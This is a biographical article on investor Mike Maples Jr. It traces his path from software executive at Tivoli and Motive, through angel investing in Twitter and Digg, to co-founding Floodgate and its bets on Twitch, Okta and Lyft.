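# Mike Maples Jr.: career from software executive to co-founder of Floodgate

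## Education and work at software companies, to 2004

Mike Maples Jr. is an American venture capitalist who invests other people's money in young private companies in exchange for shares. He and Ann Miura-Ko built Floodgate, a firm in Palo Alto, California, that specialises in companies that are just starting. According to Floodgate's biography of him, *Mike Maples, Jr*, his investments include Twitter, Twitch, Okta and Applied Intuition, and he appeared eight times in a decade on the Midas List, the annual *Forbes* ranking of venture capital investors.

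Maples's career is notable mostly because he started investing in the mid-2000s, when the cost of launching an internet company was falling fast. He raised one of the early funds for companies too small for ordinary venture firms. He had previously worked for about ten years at two business software companies in Austin, Texas, both of which went public. His firm still presents those years as his main credential from before he became an investor.

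### How a startup raises money

A startup usually spends more than it earns for years, and banks rarely lend to a company without profits or property, so the founders sell shares. Angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies, usually in small amounts, are among the first buyers. The first substantial outside investment is the seed round. If the company makes progress, it raises a larger Series A round, then Series B and so on. The money for these later rounds comes mainly from venture capital funds, which pool outside investors' money for a firm like Floodgate to invest on their behalf.

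In an interview in *Seed Capital From Angel Investors* (Patterson and Arnold, 2010), Maples estimated that in early 2005 a company had trouble raising more than $250,000 from angels, while a venture firm would typically not invest less than $5 million. Investors who ran small funds and wrote cheques larger than an angel's but smaller than a traditional venture firm's came to be known as super angels or micro-VCs. Around 2011, Floodgate was investing between $150,000 and $1 million at a time, according to Xconomy's *How Mike Maples and Ann Miura-Ko Are Opening the Floodgates*. The 2005 figures are Maples's rounded estimates, and he had a fund to promote when he gave them, but they show how wide the gap looked to an investor trying to fill it.

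Each new funding round creates new shares, which reduces the percentage that earlier investors own. Investors call this dilution. Suppose an angel holds one million of a company's ten million shares, or 10%. If the company issues 2.5 million shares to a venture fund, the angel's one million shares become 8% of the new total. Dilution does no harm if the company's value rises faster than the percentage falls. An 8% stake in a company worth $50 million is worth $4 million, compared with $500,000 for a 10% stake in one worth $5 million.

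Early investors cannot turn any of this into cash until there is an exit, which is either a sale of the company or a listing on a stock exchange (an initial public offering, or IPO). An exit can be a good or bad outcome. A company can go public and later lose most of its value, or sell for less than its investors put in.

### Stanford, Silicon Graphics and Harvard

Maples says in his Floodgate biography that he wrote video games for the Apple II and the IBM PC while in high school. He studied engineering as an undergraduate at Stanford, and in the early 1990s he worked at Silicon Graphics, which made workstations for three-dimensional graphics. Xconomy also reports that he worked there but does not give his job title. He told Patterson and Arnold that he went to Harvard Business School after Silicon Graphics. Floodgate lists his degrees as a BS in engineering and an MBA.

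Neither Maples in that interview nor his firm gives years for his degrees. He said that he lived in Austin for about ten years, and he left for Silicon Valley in 2005. This suggests that he arrived in Texas by about 1995, perhaps a year earlier, soon after his MBA.

### Tivoli Systems

His first Austin employer was Tivoli Systems, which sold systems management software that let a company's technical staff look after large numbers of networked computers from one place. Its customers were big organisations, unlike those of the consumer websites that later made Maples known as an investor.

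In his Floodgate biography, Maples says he was part of Tivoli's "startup team" and its director of product marketing. Product marketers at software companies typically work out which customers a product is for, how to describe it to them and what to tell the sales force. The job has real influence on a young company's sales but sits below top management. According to the biography, Tivoli went public in 1995 and IBM bought it in 1996. If Maples reached Austin only around 1994 or 1995, Tivoli was already close to going public when he joined. That would make "startup team" a generous description, but the dates are too imprecise to be sure.

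### Motive

Maples helped to start Motive, which was based in Austin. It incorporated in Delaware on 25 April 1997, according to its *Unaudited and Unreviewed Financial Statements*, a filing from late 2007. Maples told Patterson and Arnold that he was a co-founder, and Xconomy also reports that he co-founded it in 1997. He had at least two partners. TWST's *Scott Harmon* (2003), an interview with Motive's chief executive, introduces Harmon as a co-founder, and Next TV's *A Motive to BroadJump* describes Scott Abel as one too. Harmon called the company "venture-backed", so Maples had experienced venture funding as a founder before he became an investor. He later recalled that, to get started, Motive had to buy Oracle servers running on Solaris, Sun's operating system, and pay Exodus, a data-centre company, to house them.

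Motive's software was meant to cut the cost of technical support. Internet providers had to bring huge numbers of households online, and every failed installation meant a telephone call or a technician's visit. The provider first built a model of a properly configured connection. The software then used the model to set up the customer's equipment automatically and to find and repair common faults, often before the customer had to ring anyone. Motive's *Corporate Overview*, a 2007 brochure, reports that 97% of customers at the American telephone company Embarq were choosing to install their own connections, and that BT in Britain had avoided more than a million support calls over the previous year. These are a vendor's figures for its showcase customers, and they describe the product after Maples had left, when it could manage whole home networks rather than the single connection to a single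 PC that Motive had begun with.

While Maples was there, Motive also sold to corporate software departments. In May 2004 it agreed to supply its modelling technology to BEA Systems for WebLogic Server, which businesses used to run their own applications. Maples explained the deal to the trade press, telling Seeley (2004), in *BEA bundles Motive self-management tools with WebLogic*, that developers and administrators would be able to see how a change to an application would affect their systems, and so prevent problems or fix them early. Seeley gives his title as chief marketing and strategy officer, which is slightly broader than the "chief marketing officer" in the Floodgate biography. Two years later Motive stopped expanding this business and cut about 30 jobs to concentrate on broadband.

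Motive needed two attempts to go public. It had filed for an IPO by January 2001, during the collapse in technology shares, but apparently withdrew. The SEC (2018), the American securities regulator, mentioned the withdrawal when answering a request for one of the old documents. In January 2003 Motive bought BroadJump, another supplier of software to broadband companies. After the deal, Motive told Next TV that it served more than ten million broadband subscribers and that its revenue had reached $30 million in the last quarter of 2002. The revenue figure is hard to reconcile with Motive's later accounts, which show a smaller sum for a quarter in 2004, and may not have been revenue in the accounting sense.

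Motive went public on 24 June 2004. Its *Form of Underwriting Agreement* (2004) provided for the sale of five million shares through J.P. Morgan, Thomas Weisel Partners and Friedman, Billings, Ramsey. The company reported revenue of $24.0 million and a net loss of $2.1 million, or 20 cents a share, for the quarter that ended on 30 June (Light Reading, *Motive Reports Q2 Results*, 2004). Of that revenue, $2.0 million came from contracts that Motive had taken over by acquisition. The rest, which the company called core revenue, was 30% higher than a year before.

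The exact date Maples left Motive is uncertain. He was still speaking for the company as an executive about six weeks before its IPO, and he has said that he was investing full-time from early 2005, after moving back to Silicon Valley.

### The restatement and the sale

On 26 October 2005, sixteen months after the listing, Motive announced that it would restate some of its past results. The next month, its audit committee opened an independent review and brought in PricewaterhouseCoopers. According to CFO's *Motive Inc. Restates, Looks for Auditor* (2007), the company eventually corrected its accounts back to 2001 and removed $21 million of revenue over four years. It dismissed its auditor, Ernst & Young, and Nasdaq delisted its shares. Motive said the corrections did not affect its cash.

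Some of the accounting problems came from deferred revenue that Motive took on when it bought BroadJump. Deferred revenue is money a company has invoiced for work it has yet to do, and it counts as revenue only as the company does the work. Motive had to put a value on BroadJump's unfinished contracts, and a higher value would let it report more revenue in the following years. The committee found that Motive had not valued some of these contracts properly. The purchase can hardly be the whole explanation, though, since the corrections reach back two years before it. According to the *Austin American-Statesman*, as cited by CFO, a law firm that Motive commissioned concluded that Harmon, who had by then resigned as chief executive, and other former executives had created a culture of "excessive management pressure" to make sales without proper accounting. Harmon is the only former executive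 named in that account.

Shareholders filed five class actions accusing Motive, Ernst & Young and several individuals of misleading investors from the IPO until the restatement announcement. A federal court in Texas merged the five into one. A separate suit, *Adair v. Harmon*, accused officers and directors of breaching their duties to the company. Motive's note on the litigation refers to the individual defendants collectively as "current and former officers and directors". In November 2007, Motive agreed to settle both cases, subject to court approval. The class would receive $4.5 million from insurers, $2.5 million in cash from Motive and 2.5 million new shares. At that time, the SEC's enforcement division was also conducting a formal investigation, which Motive believed mainly concerned its earlier financial statements.

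In Motive's records, "Michael J. Maples" may refer to either Maples or his father, a Microsoft executive with the same name. Zonebourse's *Graphique Relationnel*, a French database of business connections, links Motive to a Michael J. Maples aged 81, who must be the father given his age. Seeley's article of May 2004 clearly refers to the son, because it uses the name "Mike Maples Jr."

Motive's business was not recovering. In the first nine months of 2007 it had revenue of $45.7 million, slightly less than in the same period of 2006, and its net loss grew from $19.0 million to $27.0 million. The 2007 loss included $8.0 million set aside for the legal settlements. Motive's losses since 1997 totaled $248.2 million. In November it hired Thomas Weisel Partners, one of the banks from its IPO, to review its strategic options.

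Floodgate dates the sale of Motive to Alcatel-Lucent, the French-American maker of telecommunications equipment, to 2007, but the companies' own announcements date it to 2008. On 17 June 2008, Alcatel-Lucent (2008) announced an agreement to buy Motive for $2.23 a share in cash, 53% above the previous day's share price. The offer totaled about $67.8 million. On 7 October, Alcatel-Lucent (2008) reported that the holders of about 96% of the shares had accepted. A merger then converted the remaining shares into a right to the same price, and Motive became a wholly owned subsidiary.

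Alcatel-Lucent paid about 27% of Motive's paid-in capital, which was $247.8 million on the company's September 2007 balance sheet. That figure is roughly what Motive had received for its shares over ten years, including shares it gave to employees or exchanged for other businesses. Shareholders who sold on the stock market in 2004 or 2005 may have done much better than those who held their shares until the sale.

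Floodgate describes Maples in these years as "a founder and operating executive at back-to-back startup IPOs", and Ferriss, in *The Man Who Taught Me How to Invest*, used nearly the same words to introduce him to an audience in San Francisco. Maples co-founded only one of the two companies, though a listener could easily think he had founded both and taken them public. He was an early marketing executive at Tivoli, then a co-founder of Motive, where he ran marketing while Harmon was chief executive. The IPOs were nine years apart, and were "back-to-back" only in the sense that he worked for one company after the other. His experience was fairly rare, but it was in selling software to large companies. When he returned to Silicon Valley in 2005 to look for work as an investor, he had never made an angel investment.

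## Angel investing and the founding of Floodgate, 2005 to 2010

Maples first tried to get a job at a venture firm. He told Ferriss that he called Sequoia Capital, one of the most prominent firms in Silicon Valley, to ask for an interview, but neither Sequoia nor any other firm would hire him. They saw him as a business software executive from Texas with no contacts in California and no experience of consumer internet companies. Maples thought they had probably made the right decision.

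Maples told Patterson and Arnold that, starting in early 2005, he spent nine months at Foundation Capital and another nine at August Capital. Neither interview gives his position, but he was probably closer to a guest than an employee. If the stays were consecutive, they lasted until the second half of 2006, so he made his first angel investments while he was still at one of the two firms. Xconomy reports that he worked at both firms before he started investing for himself, which doesn't fit these dates.

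### The funding gap

At the two firms, Maples was struck by how little money some new companies needed. The gap between the angels' $250,000 and the venture firms' $5 million had mattered less when founders had to buy expensive servers before they could launch, as Motive's founders did. By 2005 they could build on free open-source software, rent servers by the month, hire programmers abroad and find customers through search advertising. Many of these costs grew only as the company grew, so founders could put off much of their spending until after they launched.

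Maples contrasted Motive with Digg, a news website that he said Kevin Rose had started over a weekend for $1,500. Other accounts differ. Om Malik, a technology writer, quoted a *BusinessWeek* article in which Rose withdrew $1,000 in the autumn of 2004, paid a freelance programmer $12 an hour and rented server space for $99 a month. The programmer, Owen Byrne, disputed such accounts in Mixergy's *PR Lies Destroy Your Understanding of How Business Really Works*. He said that the publicity put his total pay at $200 or $1,000, but that he had received more, plus some equity. The $1,500 figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the equity, which is also a cost to a founder. But a single angel could have funded even several times that amount, which is all that Maples's argument requires.

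Ann Miura-Ko, who later became his partner, watched the same change as a doctoral student at Stanford. She told Xconomy that students who started companies in 2003 needed fairly expensive servers, while by 2007 and 2008 they were renting computing from Amazon and launching from their dormitory rooms. In a lecture, Stanford eCorner's *Funding Thunder Lizard Entrepreneurs* (2010), she added that the cost of building a product had collapsed but the cost of building a company had not. Founders still had to pay staff and win customers, which helps explain why so many still wanted around $1 million.

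Maples's slogan for investors was "$500,000 is the new $5 million". He valued low costs mainly because they let a company try more things. He told Patterson and Arnold that a startup able to experiment quickly could drop its bad ideas early and put its money behind the good ones. He found a similar idea in the work of John Boyd, an American air force instructor who argued that a pilot who changes direction faster can beat one in a faster plane.

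He was already describing his place in the market this way in January 2008, when he spoke at Stanford with Ron Conway, one of the best-known angels in Silicon Valley. In a recording of the event, Stanford eCorner's *Flying with Angel Investors* (2008), one speaker defines an angel as an individual who puts $50,000 or $100,000 into a raw startup. Maples said in Stanford eCorner's *A Match Made in Heaven* (2008) that a new kind of angel was emerging between people like Conway and the venture firms. He looked for founders who had already tested their idea and wanted about $1 million. He put in about $500,000 himself and filled the rest of the round with Conway and others. Maples had an interest in persuading people that this gap in the market existed, but he was describing it at the time, not inventing it afterwards to explain his success.

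By 2010 Maples called this way of filling a round the "Ocean's Eleven" approach, after the film about a team of specialist thieves. He told Patterson and Arnold that his firm would lead the round and recruit angels who were each good at one thing the company needed. He often invested alongside First Round Capital and Baseline, which had similar strategies. He also thought the gap was widening, because the typical Series A had grown from $5 million to $7 million and sometimes $10 million.

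Starting with a smaller cheque could also help founders keep more of their company. Miura-Ko gave the example of a founder who needs $5 million in total. Raising a large sum at the start might mean selling 40% of the company. Raising $1 million first might mean selling 10% or 20%, and the founder could then sell shares for the other $4 million at a higher price. If the first round takes 10% and the second takes 20% of the enlarged company, the founders keep 72%, compared with 60% if they had raised everything at once. This works only if the company makes good progress between the rounds. Otherwise, the founders may have to give up a very large share in the second round, or may be unable to raise it.

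### Odeo and Twitter

Maples made his first angel investment in Odeo, a podcasting company in San Francisco. Jeff Huber at Google introduced him to Odeo's co-founder Evan Williams, who had helped build Blogger, which Google bought. By Maples's account, Apple decided to offer podcasts free on iTunes a week after he wired his money. Most people with a portable player owned an Apple iPod, so Odeo no longer had much to sell.

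Williams looked for another business for about a year and then decided to give his investors their money back. Maples told him he owed nothing, but Williams had already agreed the plan with larger investors and wanted Maples to go along with it. Maples told Patterson and Arnold that he had agreed on the condition that Williams let him invest in whatever he did next. That was Twitter, a side project at Odeo that let people post messages of up to 140 characters. Roizen (2010), in *How to get funded by super angel Mike Maples*, puts the investment at about $25,000, which Maples moved from Odeo into Twitter in 2007.

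Reports from the time support the outline. VentureBeat reported that Charles River Ventures led a round for Odeo, and Kirsner (2005) dates the announcement to August 2005. VentureBeat also named several individual investors, including Conway but not Maples, which is unsurprising if he had put in only $25,000. In October 2006 Williams bought Odeo's assets, including Twitter, through a new company, Obvious. GigaOM's *Odeo RIP, Hello Obvious Corp* and Buyouts' *News Briefs, Oct. 26, 2006* (2006) both reported that the venture firms and angels had recovered their money.

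The sum is less clear. Helft (2013), in *I was wrong about Twitter*, wrote that Williams paid about $2 million. *Famous negotiation example from Silicon Valley*, which reproduces part of a history of Twitter, says investors put $5 million into Odeo and got all of it back. Both could be right if Odeo still had cash to return, but neither mentions any remaining cash.

Maples probably exaggerates how undeveloped Twitter was when he made his deal. He told Ferriss that Williams was still choosing between the names "Voicemail 2.0" and "Twttr" and didn't know whether it was a product. But when Williams wrote to Odeo's investors about Twitter before the buyout, the service had been open for almost two months and had registered users, though fewer than 5,000. Maples may be remembering an earlier conversation or combining several. Helft, who interviewed Williams in November 2006, found that Williams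 kept returning to Twitter and thought it had potential, but expected it to stay small and need only a handful of people.

More importantly, Maples's own accounts differ on whether Twitter had taken off before he invested. In 2010 he said that he asked Williams what Twitter did, heard that there was no plan for further features, invested anyway and left sure that he had lost his money. Years later he told Ferriss that Twitter had taken off between that conversation and his investment, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin in March 2007. He assumed that Williams had forgotten him, but a couple of weeks later Williams called to ask whether he had meant what he said. If the longer version is right, Maples invested after other investors had begun to want a stake in Twitter, and he got in because Williams kept a promise.

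Maples suggested to Patterson and Arnold that Twitter's angel round had valued the company at $20 million before the new money. At that price, his $25,000 bought about an eighth of one per cent. Vator's *When Twitter was young* gives a valuation of $80 million for June 2008, which would have made his shares worth less than $100,000. The investment built his reputation well before it could have earned him much money. In 2010 he told Patterson and Arnold that his best realised return had probably come from SolarWinds, a software company that went public in 2009.

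In 2010, Maples told the Twitter story to make fun of investors who claim to have foreseen everything, and concluded that "luck is so important". When the interviewer objected that he had chosen the right person, Maples agreed, and said his one insight was that Williams was still a great entrepreneur even though Odeo was a bad business. He later suggested to Ferriss that the secret of venture capital might be to get lucky in your first five years. This modest account is a little too simple, because although Maples could not have known that Williams's next project would be Twitter, he asked for a place in it when other investors were glad to have their money back.

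### Digg

His second investment, also in 2005, was $25,000 in Digg, a site where users submitted news stories and voted the most popular to the top of the page. Maples liked the idea but had no way to reach Digg's founder, Kevin Rose. He arranged to meet the angel investor Ron Conway at a restaurant in Palo Alto, asked for a single chance to work with him, and suggested Digg. Conway looked at his spreadsheet, saw that he was meeting Rose the following week, and invited Maples along.

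Maples recalled talking to Rose about how Digg could change journalism rather than about user retention. He also joked that he would go on hunger strike in Rose's flat if Rose refused his money. Rose and Jay Adelson, who ran the company with him, let Maples invest, though they hardly needed his money. Catholic Online's *Digg aims to raise its profile* reports that Digg raised $2.8 million in October 2005, so if Maples joined that round, he supplied less than 1% of it. He credits Rose's generosity for the chance to invest, which he calls the "booster rocket" of his career.

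Digg fell short of expectations. In 2006 *BusinessWeek* put Rose on its cover and reported that the company was easily worth $200 million. Four years later, the Newsweek piece *Digg* called such estimates "pie-in-the-sky" and noted that the company had since struggled. In May 2010 Maples was still telling Roizen that people underestimated the company.

### From Maples Investments to Floodgate

At first Maples invested his own money. In 2006 he raised his first fund, a little over $10 million, which he attributes to "beginner's luck" with his early investments. But Odeo was failing that year, and any gain on Digg was on paper. Judging by those two companies, the fund's backers were betting on his access to good founders rather than on cash he had already returned. The fund was small even for its purpose, with enough for about twenty investments of $500,000 each, before fees and with no reserve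 for later rounds. He raised a second fund of $35 million in 2008.

Miura-Ko joined that year as a co-founding partner. She had an engineering degree from Yale and had worked at the consulting firm McKinsey and then for two years at Charles River Ventures. Steve Blank, who hosted her 2010 lecture, had met her at Stanford when she was his teaching assistant. He joked that he had introduced her to Maples to get her out of his classroom because she was smarter than he was. In Stanford eCorner's *The Entrepreneurship of Venture Capital* (2010), she said that she had been looking for an idea for her own company, and that several people she asked for advice sent her to Maples. She began attending what he called "un-partner meetings" every week, where a group of angels gave him their opinions of the companies he was considering.

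Maples called her as she was driving to Lake Tahoe and suggested that she drop out of her doctorate and join Maples Investments. She said it was a terrible idea, because she wanted to be an entrepreneur. He told her to think of the firm as a "backed venture" startup rather than a venture-backed one. She thought this made no sense and was clearly marketing talk, but the phrase stuck with her. At Charles River, she had seen how much more money venture firms had raised than they could use after the internet crash, and had watched the partners return $750 million to their investors. A new firm with only two people gave her a chance to change how investors worked. She also finished the doctorate, according to Xconomy.

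The partners changed the firm's name to Floodgate in late March 2010. According to Xconomy, they did so because they wanted the firm to become a more permanent presence in Silicon Valley and because the old name left out Miura-Ko. Maples said the new name referred to helping a few companies "open the floodgates" to enormous success.

The firm has more than one founding date mainly because it was renamed. Stanford GSB's *Floodgate*, a case study summary, says that Maples founded it in 2006, the year of his first fund. Maples told Patterson and Arnold in July 2010 that Floodgate was a new fund, launched that March. Both dates are defensible, since the business began in 2006 and the brand in 2010. The podcast Capital Allocators says that Maples and Miura-Ko founded the firm together in 2006, which cannot be literally true if she arrived in 2008. Although she did not help raise the first fund,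 "co-founding partner" makes sense as a description of her part in building the two-person firm that became Floodgate.

### Thunder lizards and the arithmetic of a small fund

Maples calls the companies he wants to find "thunder lizards." The term comes from Godzilla, as Miura-Ko explained in her lecture. The monster hatches from a radioactive egg, which stands for founders who are unlike the people around them, then swims the Pacific and attacks Tokyo, which stands for the market. In this analogy, a company needs both an unusual founder and a large market.

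Maples told Patterson and Arnold that his firm had analyzed the years since 2003 and found that investors funded about 1,500 digital technology companies a year. About 80 of them eventually became worth at least $50 million, and only about 15 reached $500 million. An early investor in one of those 15 could expect to make 20 to 100 times the original stake. These are the firm's own counts, and some of the companies were too young in 2010 for anyone to know what they would be worth. But if the counts are roughly right, about 1% of companies produce most of the profit.

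Suppose Floodgate pays $500,000 for 10% of a company, and later rounds dilute its stake to 5%. These terms are realistic, since Maples said in 2010 that he typically invested between $250,000 and $1 million and wanted to own 10% to 15% at the start.

| Sale price | Value of a 5% stake | Multiple of the $500,000 | Compared with the $35 million second fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | 100 | More than the whole fund |
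| $30 million | $1.5 million | 3 | About 4% of the fund |

A $35 million fund that tripled its money on each $30 million sale would need 24 such sales just to return what its investors had put in, and most startups never get that far. A single billion-dollar sale would return the whole fund with $15 million left over. This example may slightly understate the return from early sales, because a company that sells quickly may not need the later rounds that dilute the fund's stake. With an undiluted 10% stake, each $30 million sale would return $3 million. The fund would then need 12 of them, which is still a lot for a firm that expected to make only ten to fifteen investments a year.

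Maples's $25,000 investment in Twitter did not fit this model. Even without dilution, an eighth of one per cent of a $1 billion company is worth $1.25 million. To get a fund-sized return from a company like Twitter, he needed to invest more money at a lower price, which his funds allowed him to do.

The same reasoning set him apart from other super angels, some of whom made many small bets and hoped to sell the companies early. When Patterson and Arnold asked Maples in 2010 about *Early Exits*, a book by the Canadian angel Basil Peters that recommends quick sales, he allowed that Peters might be right and that the approach might earn good returns, but he could not get excited about it. He was blunter by March 2011, when TechCrunch's *Mike Maples* (2011) reported that he did not believe anyone could make money through "a spray-and-pray-and-flip approach", that he counted only a $1 billion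 outcome as success, and that he wanted to work with the established venture firms instead of disrupting them. The arithmetic supports his preference for very large outcomes, but not his claim that selling early cannot work. An investor with a smaller fund, or one better at picking companies that larger ones will buy, could do well from $30 million sales.

He also told TechCrunch that he often turned down founders he loved because their ideas were not worthy of them. Four years earlier, he had backed Williams without seeing much in the idea.

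## Lyft, Okta and the theory he drew from his investments, 2010 to 2024

By the middle of 2010, Floodgate owned shares in Justin.tv, Okta and Zimride. Justin.tv became Twitch and Zimride became Lyft, and along with Okta they did more for the firm's reputation than any investment since Twitter. Few people would have predicted this, and two years later Primack (2012), in *Floodgate raises $75 million for fund*, named seven of the firm's companies, including Twitter, Chegg and TaskRabbit, but none of these three.

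### Justin.tv and Twitch

Maples met Justin Kan in 2007 at a coffee shop in Palo Alto, where Maples was talking to the founders of Weebly, a website builder. They had invited Kan along. *Mike Maples on Pattern Breakers*, an extract from the book Maples later wrote with the venture capitalist and Stanford lecturer Peter Ziebelman, describes Kan walking in with a camera on his cap and wires running into a backpack. Kan planned to broadcast his life on the internet all day, every day.

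Maples told him it was one of the dumbest business ideas he had ever heard. But the equipment worked, and it sent live video over a mobile phone network, which was hard to do in 2007. Maples also liked what he learned about the team. Kan and Emmett Shear had started an online calendar company, and when Google released a free calendar, they sold theirs on eBay for $250,000. That night Maples decided to write them a small cheque.

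Kan's show drew little attention, so the founders opened the site to anyone who wanted to broadcast. Advertising made it profitable, but they felt they were wasting their time. Then Shear noticed that he liked using the site to watch skilled people play video games. About 2% of users watched them too. He asked roughly forty gamers why they streamed and what would make it better, and the team built them new features and a way to earn money. Gaudiosi (2016) reports in *Twitch Co-Founder Predicts ‘Twitch of VR’* that gaming was the site's most popular category by 2011, when Twitch began. Amazon bought Twitch in 2014 for $970 million, a price that another co-founder gives in the University of Toronto's *Michael Seibel*.

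Maples told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the sale returned 84 times the money, and that he had forgotten he was a shareholder. He remembered investing in Justin.tv, which he said had turned into Twitch and Socialcam, a video app that Autodesk bought for $60 million in 2012. According to his book, the team spun Twitch out as a separate company, but Shear called it a "100% pivot" in a post that Wailes quotes in *Justin.tv / Twitch.tv / Socialcam*. He said that Twitch kept Justin.tv's staff, platform and cap table, the record of who owns a company's shares. If so, Maples's stake carried over to Twitch.

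Twitch returned 84 times what Maples invested, but the sum may have been modest. If he put in $25,000, as he had with Odeo and Digg, the investment returned about $2.1 million.

### Okta

Todd McKinnon ran engineering at Salesforce before he and Frederic Kerrest founded Okta in 2009. They called it SaaSure until 2010, according to VCBeast's *Okta*. They first planned to sell systems management, Tivoli's old business, but dropped the idea while they were the company's only two people. They decided instead to let a company's employees log in once and reach all of its online applications. McKinnon told Maples that customers had managed well enough when everything ran on Windows, in Floodgate's *How Todd McKinnon of Okta believed (even when he sometimes didn't)*, an episode of Maples's podcast. He said logging in became a nuisance once their software moved to the cloud, and they would pay to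 fix it.

Okta raised its seed round in the summer of 2009, when the financial crisis had made venture investors nervous. Seedtable's *Okta seed round*, a database entry, lists the round at $750,000. McKinnon's account suggests that Floodgate, then called Maples Investments, invested around this time, alongside the new firm Andreessen Horowitz. How much Floodgate invested is unclear. Maples was probably the partner responsible, since McKinnon credits him with helping to recruit Adam Aarons, an executive who joined in 2012.

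The first order, at the end of 2009, was worth $400. Okta then raised $10 million and spent 2010 getting five customers up and running. In one quarter of 2011, McKinnon promised investors about $300,000 of orders and delivered $40,000. Sales recovered as Okta approached bigger companies, and it beat its third-quarter target of $400,000 by $10,000. Floodgate was still an investor in December 2012, when Sequoia Capital led a $25 million round, according to Okta (2012). The company listed on Nasdaq in April 2017.

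Okta was the closest of the three to Maples's own experience because it sold software to corporate technology departments. His background in that kind of software had counted against him when he looked for a job in venture capital.

### Zimride and Lyft

Miura-Ko led Floodgate's investment in Lyft (20VC, *The Lyft Memo*, 2021). She sat on the company's board from June 2010 to May 2013 and rejoined it in June 2016. Lyft (2019) names her as a director in its IPO registration statement.

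Logan Green and John Zimmer pitched Zimride to Floodgate in 2010 as a website that helped people at universities and companies share car journeys. In Stanford eCorner's *Painting the Future* (2020), Miura-Ko recalls that they showed her how American cities had grown up along canals, railways and then highways, and argued that social networks could change transport again by filling the empty seats in cars. She told Marinova (2018), in *‘Most Powerful Woman in Startups’ Ann Miura-Ko Thinks Lyft Can Overtake Uber*, that she had been a shareholder since the company was worth $5 million. At that valuation, the 10% to 15% that Floodgate liked to own would have cost $500,000 to $750,000, but the actual sum is not public.

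In the summer of 2012, Miura-Ko returned from a Zimride board meeting and asked Maples whether they had ever funded something illegal. Maples and Ziebelman (2024), in *Why Lyft and Twitch succeeded while Quibi and Kodak failed*, write that Zimride was doing well enough but "wasn't setting the world on fire". Green and Zimmer wanted to try Lyft, a smartphone app that would let people get rides from strangers in private cars, and planned to put pink moustaches on the cars to make them less frightening. San Francisco licensed its taxis and was likely to order an unlicensed service to stop. Most American states later passed laws to accommodate such services, and Lyft went public at the end of March 2019.

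At the end of 2018, two partnerships that Miura-Ko helped to manage, Maples Investments II and Maples Associates II, held 1,535,017 Lyft shares, or about 0.6% of the company. If the stake started at 10%, dilution and any early sales had reduced it by more than nine-tenths. The partnerships' names suggest that the shares belonged to Maples's second fund, for which he had raised $35 million. Lyft had sold new shares to investors that June at $47.35 each, and at that price the holding was worth about $73 million, roughly twice the size of the fund.

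The fund's eventual return depends on when it sold. But the figures support Maples's statement to Marinova that in every Floodgate fund, Miura-Ko had made at least one investment that could return the entire fund. Marinova also credits her with investments in TaskRabbit, Refinery29, ModCloth and Xamarin.

### Failures and missed deals

Most investments in very young companies disappoint, and Maples has been open about this. Buteau, a blogger, quotes him telling Ferriss that "the magnitude of the rightness when I win" is what matters, not how often he loses. Floodgate's biography of him nevertheless names only successes.

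One of the disappointments was Gowalla, a phone app that let people announce where they were. Facebook hired its team at the end of 2011, and the service closed a few months later. Floodgate also backed Milk, which Kevin Rose started after Digg. Google hired Rose and his colleagues within about a year of Milk's $1.5 million funding round. Maples gained much less from backing Rose again than he had from backing Williams again. At the end of 2012 he supported Blueseed, which planned to moor a ship off California where foreign founders could work without American visas, but the project never opened.

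He also turned down some very good companies. In March 2011 he talked to TechCrunch about three deals he had missed. His best-known miss is Airbnb, which pitched to him in 2008. In the book he calls passing on it a "foolish decision" and recalls thinking that nobody would want to stay in a stranger's house. Not long afterwards Facebook launched Facebook Connect, which let other websites show a user's Facebook profile, so hosts and guests could see who they were dealing with. Maples says this was one reason that he and Miura-Ko backed Zimride two years later. Her account of the Zimride pitch does not mention Airbnb, although the founders made a similar argument about social networks.

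Maples may be too hard on himself here. If Facebook Connect made Airbnb's prospects good, he turned the company down before the most important change happened. The more useful lesson for a seed investor is that a company can benefit from changes that come after the investment, as Twitter later did from the iPhone.

### Larger funds and more competition

Floodgate kept its next three funds almost the same size, at $73.5 million, $75 million and $76 million. Maples told Primack that the fourth fund, in 2012, had the same investors as the third. The next two funds were larger, at $131 million in 2017 and $146 million in 2021. Floodgate then needed larger gains to repay its investors, since a 5% stake in a billion-dollar company would cover only about a third of the seventh fund.

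By then many more investors were competing for the same companies. Super angels, crowdfunding and larger venture firms all moved into seed investing in the mid-2010s, according to a 2019 Stanford GSB case study by Ziebelman and Amadeus Orleans. Founders could choose between them and ask for higher valuations. Miura-Ko told Marinova in 2018 that so much new money had also made companies far more expensive to start, partly because startups now paid almost as well as large employers. Maples had opened the firm because startups were cheap to start and short of funding, but both conditions had largely disappeared.

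According to the case study, Maples responded by analysing his past investments and developing frameworks to guide founders, because he was determined to remain a successful investor and "thought-leader". The case study is a friendly source, since Ziebelman later wrote the book with him. *Pattern Breaking Startup Ideas* (Maples, 2024) gives a more personal reason. Maples says there that about ten years earlier he had to decide whether to retire as "a lucky fool" or find out why his investments had worked. He may well have had both motives. A firm that competes for founders benefits from having a theory of startups to offer them, and Maples took most of a decade to publish his.

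### The argument of *Pattern Breakers*

Maples and Ziebelman published *Pattern Breakers* in July 2024. They start from the idea that established companies have customers, staff, suppliers and, above all, people's habits on their side. A startup with a somewhat better product has to compete on those companies' terms. Maples told an audience in Austin that "better doesn't matter when it comes to startups" (Fortune, 2025). He and Ziebelman argue that a startup has to offer something so different that customers cannot compare it with what they already use.

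A startup gets its chance from an inflection, an outside event that makes radical change in people's behaviour possible. In their book, Maples and Ziebelman distinguish inflections from trends. Solar power getting 7% cheaper every year is a trend that everybody knows about. An inflection comes when a technology becomes good enough for people to do something new. Digital cameras improved for years without threatening Kodak's business, and the inflection came when phone cameras were good enough that people wanted to share their pictures. For Lyft, Maples and Ziebelman name two inflections, Facebook Connect and smartphones whose GPS could locate a driver and a passenger.

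The book also offers a stress test for a supposed inflection. A founder has to say what is new, whom it empowers and how, and what else must be true for it to matter. For Facebook Connect to matter, Facebook had to keep the service available at a reasonable cost, and people had to trust strangers more after seeing their profiles.

An inflection is available to everyone, so a founder also needs an insight, which Fortune (2024) describes as a non-obvious truth about how to harness the change. Lyft's was that people would get into a stranger's private car if an app arranged the ride. Such insights often sound foolish or, as Miura-Ko's question about legality shows, alarming. Maples sees that as an advantage because an idea that everyone likes at once will have many competitors.

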